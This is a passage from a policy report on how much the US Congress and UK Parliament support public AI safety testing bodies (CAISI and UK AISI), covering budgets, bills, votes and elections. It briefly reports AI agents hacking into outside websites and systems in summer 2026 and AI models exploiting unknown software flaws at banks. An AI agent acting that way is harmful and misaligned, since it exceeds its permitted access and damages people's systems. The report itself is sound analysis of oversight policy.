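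Fiscal 2027 may still provide a better test. If the final law cuts the laboratories but gives CAISI a large increase, we can rule out the idea that the centre's funding merely rises and falls with NIST's. We would still need to know whether the negotiators were acting on their own judgement or on the president's request. If the final statement protected money for domestic safety testing, which was not the main theme of that request, that would suggest they were acting on their own judgement.

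### Whether NIST could spend what Congress gave it

An appropriation helps a programme only when the executive releases the money. The fiscal 2026 agreement required agencies to send the appropriators a spending plan within 45 days of enactment. Congress finished the bill in mid-January, so NIST's plan was due in early March. In their 16 June presentation, Gates and Szakal still listed the plan as "under Executive Branch review", with less than four months of the fiscal year left.

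This doesn't show that anyone withheld CAISI's money. Agencies can usually spend at a modest rate while officials argue about the plan, and existing staff still get paid. But managers tend to put off hiring and large contracts until they know their budget, and a young testing centre depends heavily on both. The phrase "up to" also makes delay harder to challenge.

According to Federal Budget IQ, the appropriators were supposed to have the 2026 plans before they decided on 2027 funding. The House committee approved its 2027 bill on 13 May, a month before that presentation, so apparently without NIST's plan. The Senate committee had punished the department for a similar failure the year before. A champion on the House committee could have insisted on seeing the plan first, though that would have delayed a bill that also funds the FBI.

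Concern about unspent money has since grown. In November the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* linked the Senate's stricter reporting and notification rules to agencies' delays and failures to spend money as Congress had directed. The foundation campaigns for research funding and considers even the new rules too weak. Such rules could matter more to CAISI than a few extra million dollars in the statement, because they would show its supporters in Congress whether the center had received the first $10 million.

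### Letters from organisations and letters from members

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations wrote to the four senior members of the House committee and its subcommittee. They asked Congress to increase funding for NIST and CAISI, without naming a figure, and emphasised America's technological leadership and public trust in AI. No legislator signed, so the letter is evidence of support for CAISI outside Congress but not of support from members.

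The letter is moderately encouraging evidence about CAISI's constituency. The signatories include AI safety groups such as FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but also Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and the Software & Information Industry Association. About two dozen organisations had signed a similar letter the year before, so the group has persisted. The largest AI developers did not sign, although three of them had backed the House's 2024 bill on the centre. Hardly any of the signatories would lose money if Congress closed CAISI, so they are a weaker constituency than NIH had.

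The letter had no obvious effect on NIST's total. Three weeks later the committee approved laboratory funding $119 million below the 2026 level, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. But we don't know what the committee would have done without the letter, and funding for the centre can rise even if funding for the laboratories as a whole falls.

A letter from members would mean more to a subcommittee's chair, who needs their votes. Members circulate many such letters every spring, usually asking for a set sum for a particular programme, and signing one is about as easy as cosponsoring a bill. But the request would be specific, so ten appropriators who asked in writing for $28 million for CAISI could not easily claim later that they had only wanted to support innovation. The letter would be better still if some of them also said what the subcommittee should cut to pay for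 the request.

### Safety research money outside CAISI

The NSF is the main federal funder of university computer science, and its budget is hundreds of times CAISI's, so a small instruction from Congress could lead it to fund more safety research than CAISI does. Congress has given the NSF many instructions about AI. The House of Representatives' report on its fiscal 2027 bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026, House Report 119-652), contains many such instructions, according to *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science.

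The passages that COSSA quotes direct the NSF to prioritise research that advances AI and quantum computing, but only encourage it to support research on AI's "implications on society". None of them sets aside money for studying how AI systems fail. An NSF official could fund a lot of safety research or none under either instruction. The difference in verbs suggests that the committee cares more about progress in AI than about its effects, which fits its general emphasis on competition with China.

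The House report also directs the Justice Department's research institute to support a new national centre on AI and digital evidence, which would develop ways to detect manipulated images and recordings. It provides no extra money for this, but it describes in detail the universities that the department should work with, including their laboratories and their record of helping investigators. This detail may mean that a member had a particular university in mind. If so, the centre has a local champion before it exists, whereas CAISI has never had one.

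Other instructions concern particular dangers. In the 2025 report, the Senate committee told NIST to prioritise tools that could stop people from using AI and made-to-order DNA to produce a pandemic pathogen, as part of a two-year research agreement with a non-profit consortium. In November 2026, Senate appropriators proposed requiring the Treasury to brief Congress on AI models that exploit unknown software flaws at banks, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). The pathogen work is safety research, or close to it, while the Treasury briefing is oversight, which provides no research money but could lead to some later.

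These passages show that appropriators readily mention AI risks in the budgets of several agencies but seldom attach a sum, so a researcher who wanted to add up what Congress spends on AI safety would have to rely on the agencies' own grant records.

### The position in December 2026

The House committee approved its 2027 bill 32 to 28. Its press release listed AI among the technologies that would help the United States compete with China, and cited the president's order on exporting American AI. The listed priorities did not include testing or safety. Press releases leave out most of what is in a bill, so the list is better evidence of what the majority wanted to advertise than of what CAISI would get.

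The Senate's version is at an earlier stage. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its text on 12 November, five months after its members had hoped to begin work on the year's bills. The first page calls the bill a draft "in preparation for markup" and has a June date with the day left blank. Five days after publication, the committee's chair, Susan Collins of Maine, had not announced whether it would meet to debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026), which cited SpacePolicyOnline. Any direction in the draft's explanatory statement therefore has less authority than the 2025 direction on catastrophic harm, which accompanied a bill the committee had approved.

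The Senate draft would also provide more in total, $81.1 billion compared with $77.3 billion in the House bill, and the two differ by $1.8 billion on the NSF. Negotiators dealing with differences that large will spend little time on CAISI. That could help CAISI, because they may accept whatever figure the staff propose.

No regular spending bill for fiscal 2027 had become law when the fiscal year began on 1 October. A stopgap signed on 2 September funds the government until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), which cites the Congressional Research Service. With only temporary funding until then, NIST would find it hard to begin expanding CAISI's budget to $28 million.

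If negotiators finish before the new Congress meets on 3 January, the present Republican chairs will have the most influence over the text. Another short stopgap would leave the final text to Democratic chairs. Van Hollen would then be the natural choice to lead the Senate subcommittee, and Grace Meng of New York, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee, would be the natural choice to lead hers. A stopgap for the rest of the fiscal year, like the one for 2025, would probably leave the centre with about $10 million and no new instructions.

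Van Hollen has strong local reasons to protect NIST. But when the Senate passed the 2026 bill, the headline of his office's *Van Hollen Statement on Senate Passage of Commerce, Justice, Science* emphasized the FBI's headquarters, NASA's Goddard centre and the weather and oceans agency, all of which mean jobs in his state. CAISI's supporters can probably count on him to resist another attempt to shrink NIST, but they will have to persuade him to put any effort into what happens to the $10 million within its budget.

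## Whether support outlasts opposition, crises and elections

As far as we know, Chris Van Hollen has never had to choose between CAISI and something he values more, and neither have most of the centre's other supporters in Congress. Legislators' behaviour under pressure is the strongest evidence of commitment, because support usually requires sacrifice only then, and uncommitted legislators rarely make sacrifices to defend a programme.

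Opposition tests support for AI safety research only when it targets the research programme itself. A senator who defies party leaders over state AI laws shows how much those laws matter to that senator, but this isn't evidence that the senator would defend a testing centre. Cuts and hostile administrations make support politically harder, whereas a frightening incident makes it easier because voters and reporters want to see Congress do something. After an incident, the useful evidence is whether the members who took up the subject keep working on it later.

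### The staff cuts and the new mission

In February 2025 the administration began dismissing probationary employees, mostly recent hires, across the government. The AI Safety Institute was so young that most of its staff were recent hires. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the same month, and the institute got its new name and mission in June.

Democrats opposed the dismissals everywhere, so a protest from one would have been weak evidence of support for the institute in particular. A Republican who defended it in public would have taken a risk, but we know of no Republican sponsor who did, though some may have tried in private. We can still compare how members wrote about the centre after the administration dropped the word "safety".

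The legislators adapted to the rebranding to different degrees. Todd Young's office welcomed it. Jay Obernolte put the new name in the first title of his June 2026 draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026). He also left "safety" out of H.R. 9363, but kept a duty to evaluate American models. A sensible champion would give up a word to protect a function, so his change of vocabulary doesn't suggest weak commitment. Young's bill provides for little beyond voluntary best practices, so his new wording protects less. Ted Lieu's bill and Jerry Moran's appropriations report kept the word "safety".

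The renaming also tested whether the centre's main opponent in the Senate, Ted Cruz, would drop his opposition. Cruz resisted Young and Maria Cantwell's bill in 2024 and said he saw it and similar bills as an extension of the Biden administration's regulatory approach, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). That objection should have largely stopped applying once a Republican administration had renamed the institute, kept it and ruled out regulation. But Young's new version went to Cruz's committee in February 2026 and appears to have gone no further. Cruz may have had other objections or other priorities.

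Most of the research functions survived the renaming itself. The centre kept testing models for dangerous capabilities but put more emphasis on security and on Chinese systems. Some of that shift might have happened under any president. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* noted that the head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute said in October 2025 that such institutes around the world were turning from theoretical threats to security risks. The centre also continued to publish for a year, until the administration ended publication in June 2026.

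Two months later, Mark Warner of Virginia and four other Democratic senators demanded to know how the administration judged whether a new model endangered national security. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Sen. Warner's office, 2026) describes the standards as opaque and the government's reactions to models from Anthropic and OpenAI as haphazard. Their complaint did concern evaluation, but all five senators belonged to the opposition, so they risked little by criticising the administration.

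### The vote on state AI laws

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote is good evidence of where senators stood on preempting state laws but almost none of their support for AI safety research, though people often cite it as proof that Congress cares about AI safety.

The Senate was using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule excludes provisions without a real effect on the budget. To satisfy this rule, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal grants for AI and broadband. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), this backfired when campaigners warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, not just of the bill's $500 million for deploying AI. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium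 for Now* counts 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, including those on children's online safety and the use of people's images, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Campaigners argued that Tennessee's protections for children and artists would still be at risk, and she backed out. She then approached Cantwell, and they joined with Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins to offer an amendment removing the moratorium altogether.

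Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) reports that at least four Republicans were on record against the moratorium by the night before the vote. The Senate then had 47 members in the Democratic caucus. If all of them opposed the moratorium, as seems likely, the amendment to remove it already had 51 votes, and the other senators had nothing to gain by voting against it. Cruz, who had fought for the moratorium, voted to remove it, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment.

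A vote like this barely helps identify which senators are committed to safety research. Suppose again that 20 of 100 senators are committed, and that Tillis is not one of them. Learning that a senator voted with the 99 then raises the probability that he or she is committed from 20% to 20.2%.

The senators' reasons also had little to do with research. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that Republican dissenters worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. Cantwell spoke about consumer protection. The moratorium would have left NIST's testing centre unchanged. A senator could even have voted to keep the moratorium because he wanted strong federal testing instead of 50 sets of state rules, which is close to Obernolte's view.

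Resistance to preemption has lasted, however. Later in 2025, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill and failed again. Fox News names Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as Republicans who had fought the original proposal and welcomed the second defeat. Blackburn has also supported evaluation, cosponsoring the Young–Cantwell bill in both Congresses. The contents list of a large AI bill published by her office includes an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program", alongside titles on children's safety and AI companions. Her breaking the bargain with Cruz does not affect our conclusions about her interest in testing.

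### The surge of September 2026

During the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked into outside websites and computer systems. In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their companies' products could threaten humanity's survival. Members of Congress made more proposals on AI safety in the next three weeks than in most previous years, but hardly any of the proposals involved public research.

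The most important attempt was by Cruz, Republican majority leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. LaCasse reports that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of their motivation. Gold wrote on 10 September in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that they might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The Next Web's *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026) gives its likely terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in court, and the law would override state AI laws. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring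 AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

CAISI's future depended on who would run the safety tests, which the negotiators had not settled. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. If she had won, the government would have needed many more testers, most naturally in the Commerce Department. But the reported terms included no money for testing or research. The senators never published a text, so a private draft could have included an appropriation or a role for the centre.

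The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Semafor's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz said he was frustrated and that his committee could not take up a bill until after the election. Punchbowl's sources said instead that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold, according to a headline relayed by Newsquawk (2026). In November Cruz still expressed interest, but he spoke of finding common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

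Cruz's continued interest after the election is mildly encouraging, because nobody would have been surprised if he had dropped the subject. But as committee chair, negotiating with his own majority leader, he had more power than almost any other senator to produce a text. He had already cancelled one committee meeting on an AI bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

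Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, almost a year before the surge (US Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme to test advanced systems for dangerous behaviour. Participation would be compulsory, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. In mid-September 2026 the two senators wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, arguing that industry-led evaluations were not enough. Solender (2026) first reported the letter in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

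This bill was the closest to a public evaluation programme of all the proposals that members promoted that month. Because it predates the crisis, it is better evidence of its sponsors' interest than a bill written in a hurry. But it provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out, so the Energy Department would have to pay for the tests out of money it already spends on something else. The same review describes the bill as a regulatory scheme in practice, because developers would have to hand over information or pay fines.

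The bill had not moved beyond its referral to Cruz's committee by June 2026, and we know of no vote on it by early December. On 30 September, about two weeks after the letter, Hawley was promoting a different approach, a bill to make companies and users liable for harm that their AI agents cause. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he does not know whether AI threatens humanity's existence but wants its makers to pay for the damage it does. He can consistently want both liability and federal testing, but his recent speeches suggest that he would choose liability if he had to pick one.

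Two senators tried to pass bills by unanimous consent. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass a bill requiring developers to build a "kill switch" into advanced models. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected and offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay, according to *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026). On 29 September Warner asked for passage of his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, and Cruz objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner promised to keep pushing the bill.

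Such a request takes only a few minutes of the Senate's time, so we learn little about the senator who makes it. We learn more about a senator who objects, because objecting means taking the blame in public. Paul and Cruz were both willing to do that at the height of the alarm, so we can be fairly sure their objections were real. They may not have objected to the purpose of the bills, though, since Cruz was negotiating a bill of his own.

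Nothing comparable happened in the House. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that it would not act before a six-week recess and said Congress should "not smother American innovation". President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

Safety campaigners also concentrated on regulation. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund were among the groups that asked appropriators for more money for NIST and CAISI. On 16 September all three signed a letter to the Senate's leaders, published by ARI (2026). The signatories asked for binding safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than federal law, which they called the minimum. They did not ask for money for public research. That made sense in a letter about a regulatory framework, but it meant that a senator could please these groups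 in September without thinking about CAISI's budget.

A crisis can produce research money. Solender notes that Congress passed a $280 billion law on semiconductors and research in 2022, after the pandemic had exposed how unreliable supplies of many goods were. It was one of several bipartisan laws from that period. In September 2026 the spending bills for fiscal 2027 were still unfinished, so members could still use the alarm to seek money for testing. The members who led the September push were publicly asking for obligations on companies instead, though money for testing may yet be added quietly to the final text.

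By 4 December Congress still had not agreed on a bill or on whether federal law should override state law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the leading ideas as safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reporting, transparency rules and kill switches. The list does not include funding for public research. An earlier AP story, carried by WFTV, did name "monitoring and research" among the Democrats' possible priorities, after data centres and safety standards.

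### Campaign money in the midterms

The Democrats' victory in November changed who controls Congress, and two groups of political donors claimed part of the credit. Public First, which wants stricter regulation and has money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which wants lighter federal rules, spent at least $54 million. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to NDTV Profit, 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two races undecided when the article appeared.

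| Network | Aim | Candidates backed | Winners | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter regulation | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| Leading the Future | Lighter federal rules | 48 | 41 | 85% |

Leading the Future's higher win rate doesn't mean it had more influence, because the networks chose their own races and many of its candidates were in safe seats. If a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance, it should expect 42 winners out of 48 even if its money makes no difference. That is one more than Leading the Future had. A network that backs 17 candidates in even contests will get at least ten winners 31% of the time by luck alone.

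To measure the money's influence, we would need to know how each candidate would have done without it. Most of the spending was in primaries, so the November results are the wrong ones to count. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely stayed out of most general elections. A candidate who won a primary in a safe district with a network's help was almost certain to win in November.

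Winning candidates may not do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after the election.

The best-known contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI transparency law, lost to Micah Lasher. With most votes counted, Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing Bores, and groups that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting him.

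This result supports few of the strong conclusions that people on both sides have drawn from it. Lasher had the endorsements of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31% the day before the vote. The attacks brought him national attention and a lot of money from supporters, so they may have helped him. They may also have deterred other candidates from taking up AI safety, which was probably their main purpose, but we can't observe how many they deterred.

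Leading the Future seems to have copied a strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, whose donors spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and frighten his colleagues. Brown won a Senate seat again in November 2026. After the Bores race, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future because OpenAI employees objected. The threat of expensive opposition may therefore be weaker in 2028, though the network can still help block bills in the Senate.

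Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law on the most advanced models, won Nancy Pelosi's old House seat in San Francisco, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law, won a House seat in that state. Public First helped both. They know the subject better than most new members, but they have mainly shown a commitment to regulation. According to Crowell & Moring, Wiener plans to pursue verified safety standards, fines, whistleblower protections and a revived US Digital Service to advise federal agencies. His California law also began planning for a public computing cluster, which suggests some interest in public research. Neither man will have any seniority, and whether they can do much for CAISI will depend on their committee seats.

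Valerie Foushee's North Carolina primary was probably the most relevant race for the research programmes, because she has cosponsored the CREATE AI Act in both Congresses. A Public First group spent more than $1.6 million to help her against a progressive challenger in March. NDTV Profit describes her win as narrow, whereas Miller and colleagues write that she "sailed" to victory. If it was narrow, the money may have saved a repeat cosponsor's seat. But her statement after the November election was about chatbot regulation, transparency and technical standards, and Public First was not campaigning on NIST's budget.

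### How much AI decided votes

Polls seem to differ widely on how much AI matters to voters. In the NBC exit poll, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The Cato Institute cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% called them the most important issue. In a Gallup poll, AI and data centres ranked tenth out of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

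These results are compatible because a voter can name any number of major factors but only one most important issue. Someone who voted mainly about the cost of living could also call a data centre's effect on electricity bills a major factor. Even in several of the NBC polls, AI ranked last among the issues offered. Cato opposes most AI regulation and has an interest in playing down the subject, but the figures it cites fit the wording of the questions.

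Polls show more clearly what voters think of AI than how much priority they give it. Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI will do society more harm than good, and 64% of Americans told AP-NORC in September that it was developing too fast. These polls give legislators good reason to sound worried about AI. But like the ballot measures on data centres, they don't suggest that voters would punish a member for letting a testing budget lapse.

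### Who returns in January 2027

At least nine of the 13 members with the longest records on AI research bills are set to return. Young, Cantwell and Martin Heinrich were not up for election. Lofgren, Foushee, Lieu, Don Beyer, John Hickenlooper and Obernolte should also return. Blackburn's return is less certain because she ran for governor of Tennessee. Michael McCaul of Texas, an original sponsor of the first CREATE AI Act, is leaving because he did not seek re-election.

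The change of majority matters more than these departures. The table shows who is likely to take the four posts with the most control over legislation and funding for CAISI, and whether each is one of those 13 members.

| Post | Chair in the 119th Congress | Likely chair in the 120th | New chair among the 13? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce | Ted Cruz | Maria Cantwell | Yes |
| House Science | Brian Babin | Zoe Lofgren | Yes |
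| Senate subcommittee that funds NIST | Jerry Moran | Chris Van Hollen | No |
| House subcommittee that funds NIST | Hal Rogers | Grace Meng | No |

None of the four outgoing chairs is among the 13, so the centre's supporters gain two important posts, both on committees that write authorizations. The senior Democrats on appropriations, Patty Murray in the Senate and Rosa DeLauro in the House, would normally chair the full committees, and neither is among the 13. Heinrich will be in the majority on Senate Appropriations, but the only long-standing sponsor on House Appropriations is Scott Franklin, a Republican, so the House panel that writes the centre's budget will have no long-standing sponsor in its majority.

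Most of the sponsors have successors. Cantwell and Young can swap the lead on their bill again. Obernolte's House bill on the centre now needs a Democrat to lead it. Foushee and George Whitesides are the obvious candidates because both improved the bill in committee. Lori Trahan could also do it if she keeps the centre in her own legislation. If none of them takes it up, we should conclude that the House's support depended heavily on Obernolte.

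A strong safety law could also bypass the centre. Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants NIST to lead model testing and verification. Hawley and Blumenthal would give testing to the Energy Department. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, wants an independent AI safety agency. Supporters of safety research may be content with any of these, since each would be a public evaluator of some kind. But a member who votes for a new agency can hardly be counted as a defender of the centre.

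The new Democratic majority will also have to decide whether to fund a centre that it does not control. Trump will still be president, his administration has moved the centre's staff closer to the White House, and Democrats plan to investigate how the administration has handled AI and chips. They will be tempted in 2027 to withhold money because of who runs the centre, much as Republican sponsors had to decide in 2025 whether to keep supporting an institute that Biden had founded. A Democratic appropriator who still gives the centre more money, and requires it to publish its results, will have passed a harder test of support than anyone faced in September.

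## Signs of support in the UK Parliament

Only ministers may propose spending in the UK Parliament, so other MPs and peers cannot add money for UK AISI as American appropriators can for CAISI, even without a request from the president. Ministers also normally command a majority in the Commons and control most of its time. Backbenchers, the members who hold no ministerial or opposition post, can therefore protect the institute mainly by influencing ministers.

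This changes how much we can learn from some familiar acts, such as sponsoring a bill. An American legislator who sponsors a bill on CAISI may well hope to pass it, while a British member who introduces a private member's bill (one from someone outside the government) usually hopes to push ministers into acting. Most such bills fail, as Brown (2023) points out in *Private Members’ Bill on Artificial Intelligence Introduced in House of Lords*. If the bill would cost money, a minister must also propose a resolution in the Commons to allow the spending, so the government can stop the bill by not proposing one.

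| Act in Parliament | Nearest act in Congress | What it costs a member | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining an all-party group or signing a statement | Joining a caucus or signing a letter | Almost nothing | Publicity |
| Asking a question | Questioning an official at a hearing | A few hours of work | An answer on the record |
| Securing a debate | Giving a floor speech | Preparation, and a slot that others want | A reply from a minister |
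| Introducing a private member's bill | Sponsoring a bill | Almost nothing in the Lords; a good slot is scarce in the Commons | Pressure on ministers; occasionally a law |
| Leading a select committee inquiry | Holding hearings and writing report language | Months of work | Evidence, and a formal reply from the government |
| Amending a government bill | Amending a bill that has to pass | Little to propose; a lot for a government MP who defies the party | A change in the law |

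The table runs roughly from the least powerful act to the most powerful, but a more powerful act doesn't always require more effort or carry more risk. A peer can write an amendment in an afternoon and, with enough votes, change the law. A select committee, a cross-party group of backbenchers that scrutinises the government, may spend a year on a report that ministers then ignore. Rebelling is weaker evidence of commitment from a peer than from an MP, because most peers sit for life and never face an election, while an MP who votes against the government can be thrown out of the parliamentary party.

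The British equivalent of an authorization would be a clause in an Act of Parliament that established UK AISI in law and defined its functions. The equivalent of a defended appropriation is harder to observe. Ministers would have to plan a cut and then drop it because MPs objected, preferably MPs from their own party, and we would probably have to rely on reporters to learn why they dropped it.

### The institute's budget

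Rishi Sunak's government initially gave £100 million to the taskforce that became the institute. The current figures come from the research budgets that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2025 for the next four financial years (DSIT, 2025). The table compares the institute's budget with three of the others.

| £ million | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 | Change over the period |
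|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | −9% |
| National Measurement System | 130 | 131 | 139 | 143 | 145 | +12% |
| UK Research and Innovation | 8,811 | 9,220 | 9,589 | 9,791 | 9,986 | +13% |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency | 184 | 220 | 300 | 300 | 400 | +117% |

UK AISI has about eight times as much money as CAISI and, unlike CAISI, doesn't have to win its budget again every autumn. But the institute and the UK's contribution to EU programmes are the only two of the nine organisations and programmes on the department's list that will get less in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. The institute's budget will fall from £66 million to £60 million, a cut of about 16% after inflation if prices rise by 2% a year. According to a footnote, the money is meant to "maintain current operations", so the government was planning for the institute to stay about the same size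 while the models it tests became much more capable. If any MP or peer objected, it attracted little notice.

The four-year plan could also change, because the department called its figures a guide and kept the right to move money away from work that was not delivering. The institute's £240 million comes from the Treasury's 2025 spending review. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists it as part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for promoting AI. Safety research was therefore about an eighth of a package meant mainly for growth, and we can't tell whether the Treasury would have funded the institute separately.

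Part of the institute's money goes to researchers elsewhere. Its £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, so it could pay for 25 projects at the maximum grant. The institute also leads the Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Grants like these helped NIH build its constituency. A few dozen British projects are too few to build a similar one, but the recipients would at least know what they had lost if a government closed the institute.

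### How the institute survived

When Labour took office in July 2024, it could have closed the AI Safety Institute without asking Parliament, because no law required the institute to exist. Instead, in their reply to a report by the Commons science committee, ministers promised to put it on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports that the planned AI bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

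The government has not introduced the legislation on the most powerful AI models that it mentioned in the King's Speech of July 2024. The King's Speech opens each session of Parliament and sets out the government's planned laws. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, complained in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026) that 20 months after the 2024 speech there was still neither a bill nor a consultation. The speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill either. According to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026), it offered only "sandboxing powers", which would let companies try out new products, including AI, under controlled conditions.

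In the meantime Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had changed the institute's name and emphasis. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) reports that he announced the change at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 and presented it as a turn towards national security and crime. This was also a minister's decision, and it didn't require a vote.

In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, abolished DSIT and split its work among other departments. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the civil service's use of AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet of 22 July. ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reports that Burnham also abolished the post of technology secretary.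 But he promoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had held a junior post under Starmer. Narayan now attends cabinet and works in both the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department.

The move brings the institute closer to the prime minister, who can protect it better than anyone else. However, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. A testing body depends heavily on a small number of specialists who could earn more elsewhere, so losing even a few would hurt it. And the institute may not stay in the Cabinet Office for long. The same fact sheet lists five other functions that are leaving that department, including a fraud authority and a unit that screens investments for security risks. A statute might not have prevented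 the move, since British law lets ministers transfer functions between departments by order, but it would have made the institute harder to close.

UK AISI has outlasted a change of governing party, a change of mission, a change of prime minister and the abolition of its department. By the usual tests, its support is durable. But ministers and officials made all the decisions that kept it going, and some of the people stayed the same. Hogarth led the original taskforce under Sunak, and Narayan has served both Starmer and Burnham. MPs and peers may have helped without doing anything visible, because ministers might have expected complaints from several parties if they closed the institute. We can't check this because no minister has tried to close it.

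Ministers also have their own reasons to keep the institute. When peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July 2026, the minister cited the sandbox bill and the "world-leading" institute, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that in October Narayan announced measures against AI risks, including the institute's evaluation of the newest models and "examining stronger legal protections". The institute is very useful to a government that isn't ready to legislate, because it lets ministers show they are acting on AI. This makes it safer for now, but we can't be sure how much ministers would value it after passing a law.

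### Lord Holmes's bill

Holmes is the clearest case of a repeat sponsor on AI in Parliament. He introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the Lords on 22 November 2023. A week earlier, his own party's government had put AI regulation on the back burner, in the words of Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023) shows that the bill got quite far for a private member's bill, reaching third reading, the last stage in the Lords, on 10 May 2024. It lapsed after Sunak called a general election later that month.

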